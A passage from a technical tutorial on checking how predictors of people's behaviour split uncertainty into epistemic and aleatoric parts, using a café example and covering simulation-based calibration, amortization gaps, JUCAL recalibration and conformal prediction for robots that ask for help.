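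De Jong and colleagues raise a related concern about systems that advise people. Users often have information that the model lacks, so they may judge a case well even when the model's estimates show high aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty. For example, a café's model without weather data would estimate high aleatoric and no epistemic uncertainty for Ben's orders, even though Ben knows what he drinks on a cold day.

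None of these experiments varied how much data the model had about one individual. A version of the data experiment could do this by lengthening a person's record while keeping the training set fixed. An ensemble of well-trained theory-of-mind networks would fail this test badly, because everything it learned about the person would lower its aleatoric estimate rather than its epistemic one.

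## Checking a split and acting when it is doubtful

No record directly shows how random a real customer's behavior is. The steps below therefore start with simulated people, for whom the developer knows both parts of the uncertainty, and then move to real ones. A predictor that fails an early step isn't ready for the later ones, which take more resources.

### Step 1: Simulate people whose split is known

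The developer specifies a population, gives each simulated person a goal and a degree of randomness, and generates their choices. Bayes' rule then gives the exact split for any record, and the developer compares that split with the predictor's estimates.

The simulated population should include both consistent and inconsistent people. Suppose half of the customers are like Ana, with either a 95% or a 5% chance of ordering tea, and half are like Ben, with either a 55% or a 45% chance. For a new customer, the exact split is 0.36 bits of epistemic uncertainty and 0.64 bits of aleatoric uncertainty. After one order of tea, the predicted chance of tea rises to 70.5% and the epistemic part falls to 0.24 bits.

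A predictor can rank customers correctly but give estimates of the wrong size, so the developer should compare the estimates themselves as well as their correlation. It can also assign nearly all the uncertainty to one part. For example, an ensemble of meta-learned networks would label all 0.88 bits aleatoric.

The simulation should also include people whose behavior violates the predictor's assumptions. If a customer strictly alternates between tea and coffee, a predictor that treats orders as independent will estimate 0.99 bits of aleatoric uncertainty after ten orders, although the next order is certain.

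### Step 2: Test the inferred distribution over people

Some predictors give a distribution over what the person may want or tend to do. Simulation-based calibration tests whether that distribution has the right width and position. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, describe the procedure:

1. Draw a simulated person from the population that the predictor assumes.
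2. Generate a record of that person's choices.
3. Draw a number of samples, say 99, from the predictor's distribution given the record.
4. Count how many samples are below the person's true value. This count is the rank.

If the distribution is correct, the true value behaves like one more sample, so every rank from 0 to 99 is equally likely. Talts and colleagues plot the ranks as a histogram and suggest about 20 simulated people per bar. With 400 people and 20 bars, any given bar will almost always contain between 10 and 32 people if the predictor is correct.

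A ∪-shaped histogram means that the distributions are too narrow on average, a ∩-shaped one means that they are too wide, and a sloped one means that they are biased. For example, if the correct distribution is normal and the predictor gives half the correct standard deviation, the true value will be in the lowest or highest tenth of the samples 52% of the time instead of 20%. If the predictor gives twice the correct standard deviation, this happens 1% of the time.

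The test needs a quantity whose true value is known from the simulation, and the dimensions of ToMnet's character embedding have no true values. A developer can instead use each sampled embedding to predict the probability that the simulated person takes some action, then rank the person's actual probability among those predictions.

Goals often come from a short list, so many samples will equal the true value. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) handles this by choosing the rank at random among the tied positions. It also fixes a more serious weakness in the usual test, which a predictor can pass while ignoring the record. Suppose half of the customers like Ana are tea drinkers, and a network gives each of them a 50% chance of being one, whatever they have ordered. The ranks are uniform, so the network passes.

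To catch this fault, Modrák and colleagues also rank a quantity that depends on the data, such as the probability of the record under each candidate. After one order, the record is more probable under the true type than under the other type for 95% of customers. For the network that ignores the record, 95% of the ranks would therefore fall in the upper half.

The ranks describe an average over the whole simulated population. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) adapts the test to the values that remain plausible given a particular set of observations. A café could use this version to check the network on the records of its actual regulars.

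### Overconfidence and the amortization gap

There is good reason to expect ∪ shapes. In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) tested methods that infer a simulation's hidden parameters from its output, on seven problems ranging from a toy example to stellar streams and gravitational waves. They measured expected coverage, which is how often the smallest region holding, say, 95% of the inferred probability contains the true value. Every method could produce overconfident distributions, whose regions contained the true value less often than they should. Averaging the distributions from several networks raised coverage on average.

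Coverage has the same weakness as the ordinary rank test. An inferred distribution that equals the population's has perfect coverage, so Hermans and colleagues advise measuring information gain as well. They also argue that scientists should prefer distributions that are too wide, because wrongly excluding a true value does more harm than failing to exclude a false one. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) restates this argument. For a system that asks questions, whether to prefer wide distributions depends on how much harm a needless question does.

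One source of such errors is amortization, which means training one network to make the inference for everyone instead of fitting a distribution to each person separately. Let p be the exact distribution for one person, q the network's distribution, and q* the best distribution of the same form fitted to that person alone. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) divides the network's error as follows:

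KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q* ‖ p) + [ KL(q ‖ p) − KL(q* ‖ p) ]

The first term on the right is the approximation gap, which remains because distributions of the chosen form can't match p exactly. The bracket is the amortization gap, the loss from using one network for all inferences.

Suppose a network always predicts a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, while the correct value is 1 for new customers and 0.5 for regulars. If the two groups are the same size, the compromise with the lowest average error is about 0.63. The network's 95% intervals will then contain the truth for 78% of new customers and 99% of regulars. A system that relied on these intervals would ask new customers too few questions and regulars too many. The two errors partly cancel in a pooled histogram, so the developer should plot a separate histogram for each length of record.

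*Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer et al., 2018), which introduced the term "amortization gap", measured both gaps for networks that encode images. The gaps were about equal on handwritten digits, but the amortization gap was much larger on color photographs. A larger encoder reduced it.

How a network summarizes a record also matters. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) traces part of the gap to averaging the observations' features, as ToMCAT does with past episodes, and recommends averaging the products of features instead. *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (2026) gives a diagnostic for distinguishing a poor summary of the data from poor inference from it. For ToMnet, the question is whether the character embedding has lost the evidence or the rest of the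 network misuses it.

A predictor can pass both steps and still fail on real people, because their behavior may differ from the simulation. When that happens, according to *BayesFlow 2* (2026), a paper on software for amortized inference, a network can give a distribution that doesn't follow from Bayes' rule under any coherent use of the assumed model. The remaining steps therefore need records of real people's behavior.

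### Step 3: Hold out whole people

A common test of a predictor holds out a random tenth of the recorded acts, which leaves nearly everyone in the training data. If the network can recognize individuals, it may already have learned the habits it is supposed to infer. Its log-loss on the held-out orders of customers like Ana would be about 0.29 bits, which suggests that it has almost nothing left to learn. But on the first order of a customer who isn't in the training data, the loss would be 1 bit.

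The developer should instead keep some people out of training entirely. For each of them, the earlier acts form the record and the later acts test the predictions. If the loss is much lower on held-out acts than on held-out people, that suggests the predictor has memorized individuals.

Margins of error should also be calculated with the person as the unit. Suppose a café tests its 50% prediction for tea on 100 customers like Ana, with 100 orders each. Each customer's orders all depend on that customer's lasting taste, so the standard error of the share of tea is about 4.5 percentage points. It would be half a point if all 10,000 orders were independent.

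### Step 4: Plot both estimates against the number of acts

The next test is to lengthen each person's record one act at a time and average each estimate over all the people. The exact averages for the mixed population in step 1 are as follows.

| Orders observed | Total uncertainty | Epistemic part | Aleatoric part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 bits | 0.360 bits | 0.640 bits |
| 1 | 0.875 bits | 0.236 bits | 0.640 bits |
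| 2 | 0.817 bits | 0.177 bits | 0.640 bits |
| 5 | 0.729 bits | 0.089 bits | 0.640 bits |
| 10 | 0.675 bits | 0.035 bits | 0.640 bits |

The aleatoric part stays level on average because a correct observer who expected new evidence to move the estimate in a known direction would have moved it already. For a single customer, the estimate does change before it settles. After five identical orders it is 0.34 bits, since the customer is probably like Ana, and after three orders of one drink and two of the other it is 0.97 bits.

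If the average aleatoric estimate falls along with the total, the method is counting a lack of knowledge about the person as randomness. An epistemic estimate that levels off well above zero suggests that the network uses long records poorly or that people's tastes drift.

A coin with a uniformly distributed bias, which Fortini and colleagues use to test their formula, is a useful reference for checking variance estimates. After n tosses, its average epistemic variance is 1/(6(n + 2)), and its average aleatoric variance is 1/6 for any n.

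With real customers, the plot should use the same people at every record length. Customers with long records are mostly regulars, whose behavior may be more predictable, so including newer customers only at the short lengths would make the aleatoric curve slope downward even if every estimate were correct.

### Step 5: Add random choices

The developer now replaces some acts with random ones and checks which estimate changes. In the image experiments of de Jong and colleagues, the epistemic estimate should stay roughly level as labels become noisier, except in extreme cases. For predictions about a person, how the estimates should change depends on whether the noise is in the record or in the act to be predicted.

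Suppose the café has observed one order of tea from a customer like Ana. The table gives the exact split if a coin toss replaces half of all orders in the record, in the future, or in both. These splits apply to a predictor trained on customers with the same kind of noise.

| Where the coin tosses are | Prediction for tea | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 90.5% | 0.286 bits | 0.167 bits |
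| In the record | 70.3% | 0.286 bits | 0.592 bits |
| In the next order | 70.3% | 0.849 bits | 0.030 bits |
| In both | 60.1% | 0.849 bits | 0.122 bits |

Noise in the record makes it less reliable evidence of the customer's taste, so more uncertainty about that taste remains. If the next order is noisy, it depends less on taste, and knowing the taste would improve the prediction less. The two middle rows give exactly the same prediction, but the epistemic part is about 20 times larger in one than in the other. A method that gives both cases the same split depends only on total uncertainty.

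### Step 6: Compare promised and delivered information

The last test uses real questions. Before asking each one, the system records an estimate of how much the answer will improve its prediction of the person's next action. Afterwards, the developer compares the log-loss of predictions made with and without the answer.

Suppose the café asks customers about one past order. For a customer like Ana, the café expects the answer to lower its log-loss on the next order from 1 bit to 0.453 bits, a gain of 0.547 bits. If the customers are actually like Ben, their answers match their next orders only 50.5% of the time, but the café still predicts a match with 90.5% confidence. Its log-loss rises to 1.75 bits, so the actual gain is −0.75 bits. About 100 customers are enough to detect this shortfall, because the standard error of the average gain is then below 0.2 bits.

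The opposite error is harder to detect from log-loss. A café that mistakes Ana for Ben barely changes its prediction after an answer, so it expects almost no gain, and the actual gain is only 0.01 bits. The error is easier to see in how often answers match the next order. The café expects them to match 50.5% of the time, but they match 90.5% of the time.

But a café that considers questions pointless won't ask any, so it won't collect this evidence. It can avoid this by asking a small random share of customers regardless of the estimate. If each question carries a penalty of 0.1, asking one customer in 20 loses about 0.005 per customer on average, even if they are all like Ben. Leaving another random group unasked would show whether being asked changes what people order.

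### Higher-order calibration

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, give conditions under which a split has a guaranteed meaning. They consider a predictor that outputs a distribution over probabilities, such as "half of these customers order tea 95% of the time and half 5%". Ordinary calibration requires the average of that distribution to match the observed frequency, while higher-order calibration requires the whole distribution to match the distribution of true probabilities among the cases that receive the same output.

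If a predictor meets this condition, its aleatoric estimate for a group of cases equals the average true randomness of those cases. Its epistemic estimate equals the average divergence of their true probabilities from the group's mean. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the data arose.

One response per case can't verify the condition, for the same reason that single labels couldn't verify a reward model's split. Ahdritz and colleagues use "snapshots" of k independent responses to the same input. Pair prediction is the case k = 2. Pairs are enough to certify a split measured by variance, but one measured by entropy needs larger snapshots.

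For a café, the input is a customer's record and the present situation, and a snapshot is several later orders by that customer in that situation. The café could collect ten orders from each new customer for whom the network predicts a 50% chance of tea. If these customers are like Ana, 91% of them will order the same drink at least nine times, compared with only 3% if they are like Ben. As with pair prediction, the orders in a snapshot must come from the same customer. The certificate covers only the kind of customer in the sample, and people who return ten times may differ from those who visit once.

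The method can also repair an existing predictor. The developer groups cases with similar predictions, collects snapshots from each group, and uses the observed mixture of responses as the new output. The theorem guarantees an error below 0.1 with 95% confidence if each group has about 1,000 pairs when there are two options, or about 8,200 when there are ten.

Ahdritz and colleagues tested this repair on CIFAR-10H, in which more than 50 people labeled each photograph. They calibrated a network on half of the 10,000 photographs, divided into 100 groups. The groups averaged only 50 photographs, far fewer than the theorem requires, but the aleatoric estimates still became more accurate as the snapshots grew, and snapshots larger than pairs clearly helped. The photographs with the largest epistemic share mostly showed objects that people recognized easily despite an odd angle or a close-up view.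 Those with the largest aleatoric share were mostly blurry or ambiguous.

The guarantee holds on average over everyone with the same output. If the network can't distinguish Ana from Ben, it can be perfectly calibrated in this sense and still give the wrong split for both.

### Recalibrating both parts with JUCAL

Many developers have an ensemble but no repeated responses. The usual repair is temperature scaling, which divides the networks' scores by a constant to make the predictions more or less confident. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, object that a single constant can't correct an ensemble that overstates one kind of uncertainty and understates the other. Their method uses two constants. If f_m is the score from network m and f̄ is the average over the networks, the adjusted score is

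[ f̄ + c₂ (f_m − f̄) ] / c₁

Raising c₁ makes each network less confident, which mainly increases the aleatoric part. Raising c₂ spreads the networks' predictions apart, which increases the epistemic part. JUCAL tries many pairs of values and keeps the pair with the lowest log-loss on held-out data, without retraining the networks.

Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on six text classification tasks, each with the full training set and with a tenth of it. Compared with other calibration methods, JUCAL reduced log-loss by up to 15% and needed up to 20% fewer options to reliably include the right answer. On most datasets, five networks with JUCAL did better than 50 with temperature scaling. With more training data, the epistemic estimate of the larger ensembles fell on all six tasks while the aleatoric estimate showed no consistent trend, as should happen when the split is correct.

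JUCAL still does not guarantee a correct split. In the earlier example of five networks that gave tea probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, the epistemic part was 0.425 bits. With c₁ at 1, setting c₂ to 0.5 lowers it to 0.15 bits, and setting c₂ to 2 raises it to 0.72 bits. The average prediction is 50% in all three cases, so the log-loss for this customer is the same. JUCAL therefore has to fit the constants on other cases, where they do affect the average, and they may not suit this one.

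JUCAL also can't add uncertainty about the person if the ensemble shows none. If meta-learned networks agree about a new customer, f_m equals f̄ for all of them, and no value of c₂ will create a difference. Heiss and colleagues describe their paper as a preliminary version, and their tests used large calibration sets of text and images.

### What a wrong split costs

Even after these checks, a developer may be unsure whether a customer is more like Ana or Ben. If each question costs 0.1, a café that mistakes Ben for Ana loses 0.095 each time it asks about a past order, and one that mistakes Ana for Ben misses a net gain of 0.305 on the first order. If the café can't observe what its customers order, for example because a delivery company handles the sales, it also loses 0.405 on every later order by mistaking Ana for Ben.

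If π is the probability that the customer is like Ana, asking is worthwhile when

0.405π + 0.005(1 − π) > 0.1

which is true when π is above about 24%. The café should therefore ask even when it thinks the customer is probably like Ben. This preference for asking depends on the price. If a question cost 0.3, π would have to exceed 74%.

### Stopping when answers don't improve predictions

One policy is to ask at first and stop when the answers prove uninformative. The simplest version stops when answers no longer change the prediction, but this relies on the model, which may be wrong. If a café mistakes Ben for Ana, its prediction will move from 50% to 90.5% after one answer, and back to 50% if the next answer differs. The prediction keeps changing although the café is learning almost nothing.

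It is safer to check whether the answers improve predictions of what the person then does. Suppose a customer is equally likely to be like Ana or like Ben, says that their last order was tea, and then orders coffee. The chance that they are like Ana falls from 50% to 16%, which is below the 24% threshold, so the café should stop asking. If they order tea instead, the chance rises to 64%, and the café can simply make tea next time.

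This policy limits the waste from overestimating epistemic uncertainty, but it asks each person a few needless questions. It doesn't help with rare, high-stakes decisions, where the system may have no later acts to learn from.

### Setting safety margins by total uncertainty

A decision that the system has to make now depends on the total uncertainty, which stays the same however it is divided between epistemic and aleatoric parts. A car that slows down because a pedestrian has a 5% chance of stepping into the road makes the right choice whether every pedestrian steps out one time in 20 or one pedestrian in 20 always does. A designer who doubts the split can therefore set the safety margin from the total, and only needs to check that the total is calibrated on people held out of training.

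Over ten encounters with the same person, however, the chance of at least one step into the road is 40% in the first case and 5% in the second, where a pedestrian who steps out once does so all ten times. Setting a margin for the whole series therefore requires a joint prediction of the ten acts, which depends on how much of the pedestrian's behavior is habit.

Margins based on the total are also wasteful when a question could have removed the uncertainty. The café would keep both drinks ready for Ana indefinitely, although it could usually find out which to make by asking one question.

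### Asking when a conformal set has several options

Conformal prediction replaces a single prediction with a set of options that contains the correct option at a chosen rate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it to decide when a robot should ask a person for help. In the paper's system, KnowNo, a language model proposes four possible next steps, the program adds "an option not listed here", and the language model then gives each option a probability.

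To calibrate the system, the researchers collect N example situations and label the right option in each. An example's score is 1 minus the probability the language model gave to the right option. For an acceptable failure rate ε, the threshold q̂ is the score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, when the scores are sorted from lowest to highest. In a new situation, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 1 − q̂. The robot acts if the set has one option and asks the person to choose if it has more.

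The right option will be in the set at least 1 − ε of the time, even if the language model's probabilities are poor. This guarantee requires new situations to resemble the calibration examples, and for the robot to succeed, the person must also answer correctly. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences, using the lowest probability the language model gave to a correct step.

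In a test with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, KnowNo chose the right plan 87% of the time against a target of 85%, and asked for help in 67% of trials. A simpler rule, which added options until their probabilities summed to a fixed threshold, needed help in 81% of trials to reach the same success rate. With a worse predictor, the guarantee still holds but the person has to answer more questions. With GPT-3.5, which was biased toward certain answer letters, KnowNo still met the target but asked for help in 86% of trials.

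The guarantee doesn't require separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, so the rule can lead to questions about noise. Suppose half of a café's customers are like Ana and half are like Ben, and the café knows which kind each customer is and has observed one order from each. It predicts that Ana will repeat her order with probability 90.5% and Ben will repeat his with probability 50.5%. With a target of 85%, the set will contain one drink for Ana and both for Ben, so the café will ask Ben on every visit and never ask Ana. Asking Ben will help only if the question is about today's order and he has already decided.

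KnowNo's robot asks useful questions, since the person usually has a particular object or place in mind. Ren and colleagues also extend the guarantee to tasks where several options are acceptable, such as bringing either of two sodas. If the set still contains both sodas, the robot asks which one to bring even though the person has no preference.

The success rate is also an average over situations. If the café lowered its target to 70%, every set would contain a single drink. The café would be right 90.5% of the time for the half of customers who are like Ana and 50.5% of the time for the half who are like Ben, so it would meet the target on average but fall well short for customers like Ben. A designer can calibrate separately for different groups, but has to know which customers belong in the same group.

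A system can use conformal sets and the value of information together. The set shows when the system can't act alone at the required success rate, and the value calculation shows whether the available question would help. If the set contains two drinks and the only possible question is about Ben's habits, the café should skip the question and keep both drinks ready.
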